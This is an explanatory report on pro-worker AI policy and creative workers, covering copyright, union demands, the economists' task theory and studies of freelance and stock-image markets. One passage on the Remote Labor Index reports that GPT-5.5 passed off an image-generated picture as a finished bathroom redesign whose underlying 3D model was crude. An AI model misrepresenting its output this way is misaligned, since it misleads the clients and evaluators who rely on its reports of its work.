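# Pro-worker AI policy and creative work: protection from displacement and unpaid use

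## What pro-worker AI means and what creative workers stand to lose

Pro-worker AI policy is a set of proposals for steering artificial intelligence (AI) so that it raises the value of human skill instead of replacing it. The best-known versions come from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their paper *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". A tool that helps an electrician diagnose a fault she could not have found alone fits this definition, but a robot that installs cable in her place does not, even if it lowers the cost.

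Creative workers are people who write, draw, compose, perform, design, translate or report for pay, whether on staff or freelance. They have two complaints about AI. The first is displacement, which means they lose work or pay because AI does tasks that people used to do for money. The second is unpaid use, which means companies train AI on their work without permission or without payment. Either can happen alone, but they often happen together, as when an illustrator loses orders to an image generator that was trained partly on her portfolio.

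Unpaid use can occur without displacement, as it does with family photographs. In *The writers' strike is partly about AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) objected that AI companies were using images from the internet without permission or compensation, including family photos as well as pictures from professional agencies. A parent whose holiday snapshots went into a training set has a grievance but has not lost any work, since nobody was paying for the snapshots.

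AI can displace workers even when nobody uses their work without permission or pay. Acemoglu and colleagues describe firms that train AI on their own employees' expert performance until the experts become expendable. A company with staff translators, for example, has paid for every translation through wages and normally owns them all. Even if it also asked each translator for consent and paid a bonus for the training data, the translators could still lose their jobs.

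### How training uses existing works

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train it on an enormous number of existing examples. For a text model, they gather these mostly by "scraping", which means using automated programs to copy pages from the web. Acemoglu and colleagues list websites, social media, YouTube, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs among the sources. Software then cuts the text into words or parts of words, and the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts them to make the right answer slightly more likely. Many image generators instead learn to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures, using the captions as a guide.

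The finished model consists of those numbers rather than a library of the works, although models can sometimes reproduce passages or pictures that turned up often in training. Each novel or photograph shifts the numbers a little, and its effect is mixed with those of millions of other works, so it is very hard to establish afterwards which work contributed to which output. A radio station can log the songs it plays and pay for each, but there is no such simple method for a model's answers.

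Creative work can enter an AI system at several stages. *AI for creative workers*, a 2025 manifesto from Britain's federation of trade unions, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), lists four: commercial data mining, training, prompting or fine-tuning a model with someone's work, and outputs that reproduce or imitate it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit a model to a particular job. One newspaper article could pass through all four stages. A developer might mine it and train a general-purpose model on it, another firm might use it to fine-tune a specialised tool, an office worker might paste it into a chatbot for a summary, and a chatbot might reproduce a passage in an answer to somebody else. The TUC wants room for different terms and rates in each case. That seems sensible, but it also means that "paying for training" covers only part of what creators have in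 mind.

### What copyright covers, and who owns it

Copyright gives the owner of an original work the exclusive right to copy, distribute, adapt and publicly perform it for a long but limited time. It protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes, but not facts, ideas or a manner of working. An illustrator can stop a company from printing her drawings on mugs, but she can't stop another illustrator from learning to draw the way she does.

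This boundary matters for both harms. Developers make copies when they assemble training data, so copyright is the obvious law to invoke against unpaid use, though courts and governments disagree about when training requires permission. Displacement mostly happens through what copyright doesn't protect. A model that has learned to write serviceable product descriptions can compete with copywriters without reproducing any of their sentences.

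The person who makes a work usually owns the copyright at first, with a large exception for employees. American law calls what an employee creates as part of the job a "work made for hire" and treats the employer as its author. In Britain, the employer is the first owner unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. Staff reporters therefore normally do not own the copyright in their articles, nor do designers employed by game studios normally own it in the characters they design.

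By contrast, a freelance photographer hired by a magazine for a day owns the copyright in her photographs unless she signs it away. American law also lets freelancers and clients agree in writing to treat certain commissioned works as made for hire, including translations, contributions to magazines and parts of films. According to the TUC, those who hire creative workers routinely require them to give up all rights permanently, as a non-negotiable condition of getting the job.

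The copyright owner, or "rights holder", is therefore often a publisher, a record label or a studio. If AI companies had to get the rights holder's permission to train on a work, a freelance illustrator who kept her copyright could refuse, but a staff reporter would not benefit directly, because her employer could agree without consulting her.

### From *Power and Progress* to nine policy directions

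The economists' proposals began with *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics with James Robinson. They argue in it that better machines do not automatically enrich workers, and that societies can choose which kinds of machine they develop. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, they say explicitly that redirecting technology need not involve blocking automation. They want a better balance, with more tools that make people productive in their present jobs, create new tasks, supply usable information or connect people who have different skills. Their main example is teaching, and they mention entertainment only in a list of other fields where something similar might be possible.

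The book's broad policy agenda included subsidies for socially beneficial technologies, the break-up of big technology companies, stronger privacy protection, lower taxes on labour and higher ones on capital, a tax on digital advertising, and rights for individuals to own their data (The Irish Times, 2023). Global Policy's *Book Review* judged the chapter interesting but a bit thin on the politics that might bring these policies about.

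Creative work became a central concern for a few months that year, when the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike partly over AI. Acemoglu and Johnson addressed both displacement and unpaid use in one newspaper article. On displacement, they called it "entirely reasonable" for writers to demand that AI remain a tool under workers' control. On unpaid use, they proposed voluntary "data unions", open to anyone who puts images on the internet, and called for lawsuits against practices they considered, in many instances, blatant copyright violation. In August they wrote about the strike again, with Austin Lentsch, a policy fellow at MIT, in Diplomatic Courier's *The Hollywood Writers' AI Fight Is Everyone's Fight*. Using the American car industry as their model, they argued that workers shared in the gains from new machinery only once it had created new tasks and workers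 had enough bargaining power to demand higher wages. Because Hollywood's writers were unusually well organised, the three expected other knowledge workers to have even less of a chance if the writers failed.

The September policy memo, which Autor co-wrote, is narrower. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, recommended five federal policies:

- equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms
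- limits on workplace surveillance through health and safety rules, with some way of giving workers a voice in how the technology develops
- more public money for research on AI that complements people
- a centre of AI expertise inside government
- use of that expertise to advise on which tools publicly funded schools and health programmes should adopt

All five concern the direction of technology or conditions at work. None covers training data, and the data unions of four months earlier no longer appear. The three mainly had teachers, nurses, medical technicians, electricians and plumbers in mind. The memo does mention advertising copy and translation, as examples of what generative AI can already do.

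That November, *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (Acemoglu, 2023), a submission to a US Senate forum, urged legislation to clarify property rights over data and support a working data market. This time the argument was that free data discourages companies from investing in better data. Legislation could solve that efficiency problem without creators receiving anything, if employers and platforms ended up with the property rights.

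The fullest version is the February 2026 paper that Acemoglu and his two colleagues wrote for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They sort technologies into five categories and consider only one, technology that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. Four of their nine policy directions are to shape AI in health care and education, build AI expertise in government, direct research grants towards tools that collaborate with workers, and run prize-style competitions among developers. They would also tax labour and machines more evenly, enforce antitrust law, give workers a voice, discourage what they call "expertise theft", and loosen occupational licensing.

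Of the nine policy directions, discouraging expertise theft is the one that addresses the complaint about unpaid use. The passage on it lists writers, journalists, artists, musicians and translators among those whose work AI companies take. The other eight directions are general labour-market and technology policy. One of them, looser licensing, can do very little for creative workers, since nobody needs a licence to write novels or draw.

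The 2026 paper considers it likely that AI will automate many core roles in translation and many creative tasks, such as illustrating, animating and writing. Its five worked examples of pro-worker tools are for electricians, cleaners, teachers, patent examiners and food couriers with hearing impairments, not creative workers. Its general argument for collaboration over automation also applies poorly to creative work. The paper argues that fallible AI is better suited to assisting experts than replacing them, because a tool that replaces an expert must be nearly flawless, while one that assists can be useful despite its faults. This is persuasive for surgery, where a single error may be fatal, but less so for illustration, where a client who wants a picture for a brochure can throw away nine bad ones and keep the tenth.

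### What unions and their allies add

The TUC's manifesto starts with the people whose work goes into AI models. It defines creative workers by what they do, so a teacher who writes course materials counts along with a novelist or an actor. Its demands are more specific than anything in the economists' proposals. The central one is an opt-in rule, under which companies may mine and train on protected work commercially only after the workers and rights holders concerned have expressly agreed. The TUC also calls for a right to have work removed from commercial training sets, payment for past and future use, protection for a person's face and voice, and labels on AI-generated material. It wants payment schemes to benefit workers, not the studios or distributors that may have acquired their rights.

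The manifesto offers less protection against displacement. The TUC says new technology should not erode creative workers' pay, and asks the government to monitor the effects. It also supports collective bargaining and a regulator to oversee how organisations use AI. But an employer that got consent and paid for all the work used to train a model could still replace people with that model, unless a union agreement or the regulator prevented it.

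In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the labour movement, is issuing a series of policy briefs with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (the AFL-CIO is the main American federation of unions) and two other groups, Workshop and We Build Progress. The series focuses on workers' security and power, whatever AI turns out to do. The first brief, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, came out in October 2026 and covers unemployment insurance. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* followed on November 30. It backs the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen the right to organise, on the grounds that unions have already won contract terms against surveillance and job displacement.

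Copyright appears in only part of this American programme. Protecting copyright and intellectual property is one of the AFL-CIO's eight principles for AI from October 2025, according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches "Workers First Initiative on AI"*. But the letter in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which the same four groups organised, mentions discrimination, privacy, surveillance and economic stability but not copyright or training data. The Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors both signed the letter.

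### Two tests for every instrument

These packages overlap, and each combines quite different kinds of measures, so it is more useful to ask the same two questions about each measure than to judge any package as a whole.

An instrument passes the displacement test if creative workers keep work or pay that they would otherwise have lost to AI. Unemployment benefit fails because it does not bring back a translator's lost clients, though the translator may badly need the money.

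A policy can secure payment for creative workers without requiring their permission, or the reverse. A levy on AI companies could pay a novelist whom nobody had asked, while an opt-in rule could let her refuse the use of her work but earn her nothing. What a policy secures may also differ between a freelancer who kept her copyright and a staff writer who never had any.

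## How the theory sorts technologies, applied to creative work

Most of the economists' proposals aim to change which technologies companies build. The proposals can protect creative workers only if someone can tell which tools will make those workers' skills more valuable and which will make them less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues have a theory for telling these tools apart, though they explain it mainly with examples about electricians and aircraft mechanics.

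### Tasks and expertise

The theory treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An illustrator reads a brief, sketches ideas, draws the picture, revises it, prepares a file for the printer and follows up on the invoice. Machines usually take over some of these tasks before others, so a job can survive while the tasks in it change.

Expertise is the know-how that a particular task requires, and it commands pay only if it is both needed and scarce. Air traffic controllers in the United States typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in three days. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish expertise from broad skills such as creativity, which hold their value better because they are useful in many fields. But an illustrator whose drawings no longer sell still has to find someone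 who will pay for her creativity in another form.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, propose a model in which automation can move pay and employment in opposite directions. If software takes over the easier tasks in a job, fewer people qualify for what remains, and their pay tends to rise. If it takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, illustrate this with accounting and inventory clerks. Over about four decades, software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Software took over complicated tracking and pricing from inventory clerks, whose wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

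The same task can also be easy in one job and expert in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. Rough sketches may be similar in illustration. An art director could be glad to hand them to an image generator, but a junior illustrator earns much of her living from them and learns the trade by making them. Autor and Thompson raise this problem for junior programmers, and expect apprenticeships or other training schemes to replace the lost entry-level jobs if enough employers need experienced people.

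### The five categories

The table shows what Acemoglu and colleagues predict for each type of technology. This report adds the examples from creative work, because the original examples are mostly about electrical cabling.

| Category | Example from creative work | Productivity | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | A tablet on which an illustrator draws faster | Up | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
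| Capital-augmenting | A faster computer for rendering an animator's frames | Up | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A program that makes finished pictures from a client's description | Up | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Templates that let a shop manager design her own poster | Up | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | The film camera, which created work for camera operators | Up | Up | Up | Yes |

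All five raise productivity, so a creative worker can't use productivity to judge whether a technology is good for her. The labour share, meaning the part of the value produced that goes to workers, depends on who or what does the tasks. With a better tablet, the illustrator does the same tasks as before, so her share hardly changes. Her income may still fall if faster drawing pushes down prices and she doesn't sell enough extra pictures to compensate.

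Expertise-levelling technology helps some workers at the expense of others. Ride-hailing apps let people drive for a living without knowing a city's streets or owning a taxi licence, and far more people began to do so. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 per cent of the American average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the new drivers gained, since they evidently preferred driving to their other options, but do not call the technology pro-worker.

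### What automation does to income

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Workers' income from a product is its price, times the quantity sold, times labour's share of the revenue. Suppose the illustrators in a small market sell 100 pictures a month at $400 each and keep 90 per cent of the revenue, while the rest pays for software and equipment:

400 × 100 × 0.9 = $36,000

Then a picture generator arrives. The price falls to $150 and buyers order twice as many pictures, but only 40 per cent of the revenue now goes to the people who write the prompts and touch up the results:

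150 × 200 × 0.4 = $12,000

Buyers are better off because they get twice as many pictures for $10,000 less. Workers have lost two thirds of their income, and sales would have to reach 600 pictures, six times the original number, to restore it. Workers would have earned $27,000 at the new price and quantity if labour had kept its 90 per cent share, so the smaller share accounts for $15,000 of the $24,000 they lost.

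Illustrators can recover much more easily from a labour-augmenting tool. If a better tablet cuts the price of a picture to $300 and the illustrators still keep 90 per cent, they need to sell only 134 pictures to earn what they did before. Under the theory, automation is therefore worse for workers than a tool that only speeds them up, even when both make pictures cheaper.

The sum leaves out anything the illustrators earn elsewhere with the time they no longer spend drawing. In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF considers that omission the central mistake in the economists' approach. It argues that much of the growth in living standards came from doing old tasks with less labour, and that a standard technologies can fully meet only by creating new tasks would have rated the tractor poorly. It cites official US figures showing that about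 66 per cent of people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years were working again when surveyed. Most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that technologies outside their pro-worker category can be socially desirable, so ITIF overstates how much they reject. Its figures are also a poor guide to freelance illustration. Such a survey would probably miss an illustrator who loses half her clients, because she has not lost a job in the usual sense. ITIF's other main argument is that automation frees people from jobs they dislike, such as packing boxes or driving taxis. But many illustrators accept low and irregular pay because they want to draw, and one who moves to an equally well-paid office job still loses the work she chose.

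### Why new tasks are the exception

Under the theory, only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker, because it requires expertise that hardly anyone has yet, which raises both the price of that expertise and labour's share of the value. The people who take up these tasks do not undercut anyone, since nobody was doing them before. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and the paper's examples of workers whose occupation depended on an invention include television actors.

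The authors admit that most real technologies mix several categories. Sound film, for example, created tasks for dialogue writers and sound editors but put the musicians who had accompanied silent films in cinemas out of work. Camera operators and cinema pianists therefore had good reason to disagree about whether film technology was pro-worker.

### Word processors and screenwriters

Acemoglu and colleagues use Hollywood's screenwriters to show that automation can be harmless to the people who adopt it. The writers welcomed word processors, which saved them hours of retyping, but resisted generative AI, which became an issue in their 2023 strike. Both technologies automate tasks. But studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to construct a story, and word processors didn't reduce the value of that expertise, whereas AI threatens to.

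Word processors do not fit neatly into the theory's five categories, in which automation makes existing expertise obsolete. They made typists' expertise obsolete, but not screenwriters'. For a creative worker, it is more useful to ask whether a tool takes over the part of her work that clients pay for than whether it automates something. Software that transcribes interviews saves a reporter typing, but if it also writes the article, her editor may need fewer reporters.

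### Three tools for an illustrator

The paper's fullest example is three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. An "Automator" instructs untrained people step by step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. An "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, completes their paperwork and gives them practice cases. "Liftoff" prepares mechanics to work on spacecraft, a growing field with almost no workforce. Similar tools could exist for illustrators.

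Her Automator would be a picture generator that the client uses directly. A marketing assistant types a description and picks one of forty versions. He doesn't need to draw, so the client has no reason to pay for drawing expertise, even if somebody still has to run the program. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the mechanics' Automator to reduce pay even if airlines hire more people to use it.

The illustrator's Assistant would work inside her drawing software. When she sketches a Lisbon street in the 1890s, it points out a tram from the wrong decade, corrects the perspective and fills in the flat colours. With its help she might complete a graphic novel she would once have turned down as too much work for one person. This resembles the paper's idea of a tool that extends expertise, but some people would still be worse off. She would no longer need to hire a colourist, and less experienced illustrators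 could now compete for her commissions. The paper acknowledges the same drawback of increased competition for mechanics.

An equivalent of Liftoff for illustrators is harder to imagine. Perhaps publishers could sell picture books whose stories change with a child's choices, so that every character has to look right in scenes nobody has drawn. Illustrators might then learn to design rules for how their characters move, age and react, as well as the characters themselves. A tool that taught them this would help only if many readers wanted these books and AI could not do the designing itself. Rocket companies supply the demand for the mechanics' skills, and the software only trains people to meet it, but illustrators have no obvious source of such demand.

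None of this addresses unpaid use. The mechanics' Assistant learns from a vast collection of cases handled by experienced technicians, and nothing in its description indicates that they gave permission or were paid. Acemoglu told a panel that pro-worker tools need expert data from the relevant field, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*. A helpful drawing assistant might therefore need more good illustrations for training than a cheap picture generator. It could meet the definition of pro-worker AI even if its developer paid illustrators nothing for the training data.

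### Can a tool spread expertise and keep it scarce?

Soon after the paper appeared, the economist Joshua Gans objected that its definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox, because it requires a technology both to expand workers' capabilities and to raise the value of their expertise. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that expands workers' capabilities will tend to give more people the same capability, which makes that capability less scarce and so less valuable.

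Gans compares expertise-levelling technology to education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Mass schooling ended their advantage, but he knows of nobody who thinks universal education was bad for workers. He sees his own teaching the same way, since it gives people skills that others already have.

The best reply in the paper is partly a concession. Acemoglu and colleagues say explicitly that a tool letting anyone do anything without expertise would not be pro-worker, because it would destroy the scarcity value of labour. Liftoff is different because it moves people into a field where demand is growing and there are hardly any incumbents to undercut. Scarcity depends on how many people can do something relative to how much of it buyers want, so a capability can spread and remain scarce as long as demand grows faster than the number of people who have it.

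This can't last indefinitely. The authors admit that today's trainees will eventually become incumbents, who may resent a second version of Liftoff that trains their competitors. Evidence on earlier new occupations suggests how the advantage fades. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compared the job titles people wrote on American census surveys with an official list of occupations. It counted any title added to the list since 1970 as new work, and found that 18 per cent of workers had such a title in 2011–2023. These workers earned about 1.8 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was 3.8 per cent where the new work was linked to technology and 1 per cent elsewhere.

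The premium was also larger for newer titles. It was about 4.7 per cent for titles added to the list between 2000 and 2018, about 1.6 per cent for those added between 1980 and 2000, and zero for those from the 1970s. This pattern fits the idea that expertise is scarce at first and then spreads, though the newest jobs may have been better paid from the start. The average premiums are small compared with the two-thirds loss in the invented example, so new work would help a displaced illustrator mainly by giving her a job, not by paying her much more than a similar worker earns in an older job.

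Gans is right that "pro-worker" is an odd name for a standard that would count mass literacy as ambiguous because scribes lost their advantage. But the scribes' point of view is what matters for creative workers facing displacement. An illustrator wants to know whether she will keep her commissions, and it doesn't help her that thousands of other people can now make pictures.

The reply does not answer Gans's other complaint, that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will end up in. Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this. They describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and an Amazon app that monitors delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little technologically. The difference lies in the intention behind their use. The illustrator's Assistant could likewise change category if an agency gave it to trainees and cut its rates. Gans also doubts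 that the paper identifies a market failure that would justify its policies, a dispute that belongs with the discussion of taxes and public spending.

### Does automation have to be nearly flawless?

The economists' premise that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert is weak wherever a client can easily reject bad work, as with the brochure pictures. Suppose a program produces an acceptable picture only one time in ten. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one acceptable picture in twenty would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The true chance would probably be lower, because a program that gets a bicycle wrong will often get it wrong again, but a client can look through twenty pictures in a minute or two.

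This works only if drafts are cheap and the client can recognise a good one. Someone who doesn't read Japanese can't choose the best of twenty Japanese translations. An editor with twenty versions of a news story would have to check the facts in each, and sending a reporter might be quicker. On this premise, investigative journalists and translators of contracts are better protected than illustrators or writers of advertising slogans.

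The Remote Labor Index, a test run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, provides some direct evidence on larger commissions. AI systems attempt real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, animation, audio and architecture, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the center's mid-2026 report on the test, found that the best system, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. In one project, it recreated an engagement ring with a different stone far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional standard.

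Checking such work can take expertise too. For a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had faked with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this. An AI checker would often miss such flaws too. One built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.3 per cent.

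Drafts of complex projects are not especially cheap either. The test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each, so twenty versions of an animated advertisement could cost as much as $3,000. But matching a professional is a demanding standard. Many clients would presumably accept a slightly worse animation at a much lower price, and the animator would still lose the commission.

### How distant is AI that can replace most experts?

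The paper's optimism about collaboration also depends on how soon machines could exceed all human capabilities, which Acemoglu and colleagues call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They believe AGI is distant, although they can't rule it out. At the MIT panel Acemoglu called the pursuit of AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws effort away from tools that help people. In July he was still calling for a change of direction, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

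The word "distant" has become harder to defend since February. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year, and developers have since released stronger models than Fable 5. Staff at the research group Epoch AI have also been testing AI on their own regular tasks, which include graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent on the group's marking scheme. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both models and four others, and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

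High scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index would not prove that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the test projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real clients often don't know what they want until they have rejected two or three versions, and part of a designer's skill is working that out with them.

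Many creative workers could lose work to AI before AGI arrives. A picture generator can replace an illustrator on commissions without being able to run a company or repair a plane. The timing of AGI matters more for the remedy, because a tool that helps her today will protect her only while she adds something to what AI can do alone. In chess and Go, teams of people and computers briefly outperformed either alone, until the computers improved and no longer benefited from human help. Autor and Thompson suggest that customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050, when an illustrator who is now thirty will probably still need to earn a living.

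Acemoglu and colleagues answer that governments should prepare for several possible futures instead of planning for only one. This is a good reason for governments to support assistive tools even if AGI may arrive soon, but a weaker reason for creative workers to rely on those tools.

### New creative tasks so far

The theory holds that new tasks protect workers, so its promise to creative workers depends on AI creating some. The most recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported that clients were requesting AI in more kinds of work and combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from this kind of work. Larger budgets also do not necessarily mean new expertise, since clients may be adding AI to projects that were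 already large. Illustrators who have lost commissions may not be the people hired for these projects.

Some of the tasks that AI has brought to creative work seem new only in name. People can easily learn to write prompts for simple pictures. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about Amazon's warehouse pickers, whose pay was low because many people already had the skills for this new occupation. Correcting a machine translation requires expertise that translators already had, and the client may want fewer hours of it. Writers and artists can also earn money by producing or rating examples for AI developers, but they may be training their own competition.

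Directing image and video generators over a long project is a stronger candidate. Keeping a character's face, clothes and way of moving consistent through a whole film may take judgement that few people have yet. But developers are trying to automate that too, and it's too early to know whether this work will support a lasting occupation.

Official statistics will be slow to settle the matter. American agencies recognised "data scientist" as an occupation only in 2018, a decade after people began using the title, and the list of titles that Autor and colleagues used also ends in 2018. Governments can sometimes speed up the creation of new work, though the best-documented case is from the Second World War. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), American counties where the government had commissioned wartime factories had a share of workers in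 new occupations 0.35 percentage points higher by 1950 than similar counties.

New tasks often go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. In the census data, workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new occupations and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. If directing AI generators becomes a well-paid profession, producers may prefer to hire a 29-year-old who has never illustrated a book over a 58-year-old illustrator.

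## What generative AI has done to creative jobs and pay

The theory predicts that illustrators will lose income once clients can get finished pictures straight from a program. Economists now have about four years of data on whether this has happened. The most convincing studies compare work that AI could do with work that it couldn't, before and after the release of a new model.

A before-and-after count of writing jobs could overstate AI's effect because clients may have cut their spending on everything. Suppose writing jobs on a freelance platform fell from 1,000 a month to 700 after ChatGPT came out, while jobs that AI couldn't do fell from 1,000 to 900. Writing jobs would probably have fallen to about 900 anyway, so AI accounts for the other 200 lost jobs, or about 22 per cent of that 900. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both kinds of work would have changed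 by the same percentage without AI.

### Writing and translation on freelance platforms

Freelancers tend to notice a fall in demand early, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed freelancers on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* because conventional employment statistics may miss the early effects of AI, as they explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* They found that work and earnings fell in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT and to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that in writing services, the number of jobs a freelancer got each month fell by 2 per cent and monthly earnings fell by 5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which also summarises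 the study, notes that high-quality freelancers lost out too.

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs clients posted on a large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. The fall was 30 per cent for writing alone, and posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared.

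These losses look much bigger than those Hui and colleagues found, but both results can be right. A copywriter who sees fewer job advertisements can apply for more of them, accept lower pay or switch to other work, and many advertised jobs never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues also found that competition for the remaining jobs increased.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues estimated in *Winners and losers of generative AI* that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell to between 20 and 50 per cent below its expected trend, with the steepest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. *AI and Jobs* (2023), an early study of a freelance platform, found that translators got less work and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers got more work and earned more. In some fields, freelancers benefited from the first version of ChatGPT but lost out after the stronger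 GPT-4 arrived, which suggests that an assistive tool can stop protecting its users within months.

Most of these estimates cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. Newer figures come from staff at OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies have an interest in the results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that job posts for content writing, which includes blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork job posts between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. The table shows how the creative categories changed over the following year. The 2026 shares and the percentage-point changes come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from them.

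| Category | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

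These are shares, so a category can gain share while its number of posts shrinks. Mobile app development grew so quickly that the average share of the other categories fell by about 2 per cent. That could explain the slight fall in graphic design's share but not the fall in content writing's.

Chin and colleagues also compared how common each kind of work was on ChatGPT and on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but only 1.3 per cent of Upwork posts. In 43 of 63 categories, the change in Upwork share since 2023 was consistent with clients using ChatGPT to do the work themselves. Among these, categories with heavy ChatGPT use lost share and those with light use gained it. The other 20 categories went the opposite way, so substitution is only part of the explanation. The report has no difference-in-differences comparison group, so it cannot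 show how much of the decline AI caused.

### Pictures, with and without AI

The best evidence on images comes from a large marketplace for stock images, which are ready-made pictures that companies and publications license. In December 2022, the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images if artists labelled them, but it kept its ban on AI for "editorial" images, which show real brands or accompany news. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this difference to compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they mostly weren't. The study uses about 3.3 million images by some 62,000 artists.

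*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) provides the latest estimates. Total sales rose by 82 per cent where the marketplace allowed AI, while sales of images made without it fell by 28 per cent. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29 per cent. As a rough illustration, a market that used to sell 100 images a month, practically all made without AI, would now sell 182, of which 72 (about 40 per cent) would be made without AI.

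Some of these figures changed a lot between versions. In the 2025 version, total sales rose by only 39 per cent and the number of artists working without AI fell by 23 per cent. The rise in sales is therefore less certain than the fall in artists. That fall may also be somewhat exaggerated, because a photographer who switches from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups adds to the number of artists in the comparison group.

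Losses were larger for pictures without people. A picture of a recognisable person needs a release from that person, and Goldberg and Lam suggest this is harder to obtain for an AI-generated likeness. In small niche markets, almost all production shifted to AI.

The marketplace charges the same price for every image and pays the artist 33 per cent of it. If a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, the artist gets about $1 for each one used. Because the price is uniform, the study can show lost sales but not falling prices. An illustrator who negotiates each commission could get fewer commissions and lower fees.

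Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese platform where artists share illustrations and comics. In October 2022, the company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator for the kind of art shared on Pixiv. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with only 4 per cent of comics, because the generator struggled to draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1 per cent less than expected, based on uploads by comic artists. The fall was 14.3 per cent for creators who linked to commercial websites, such as those selling subscriptions.

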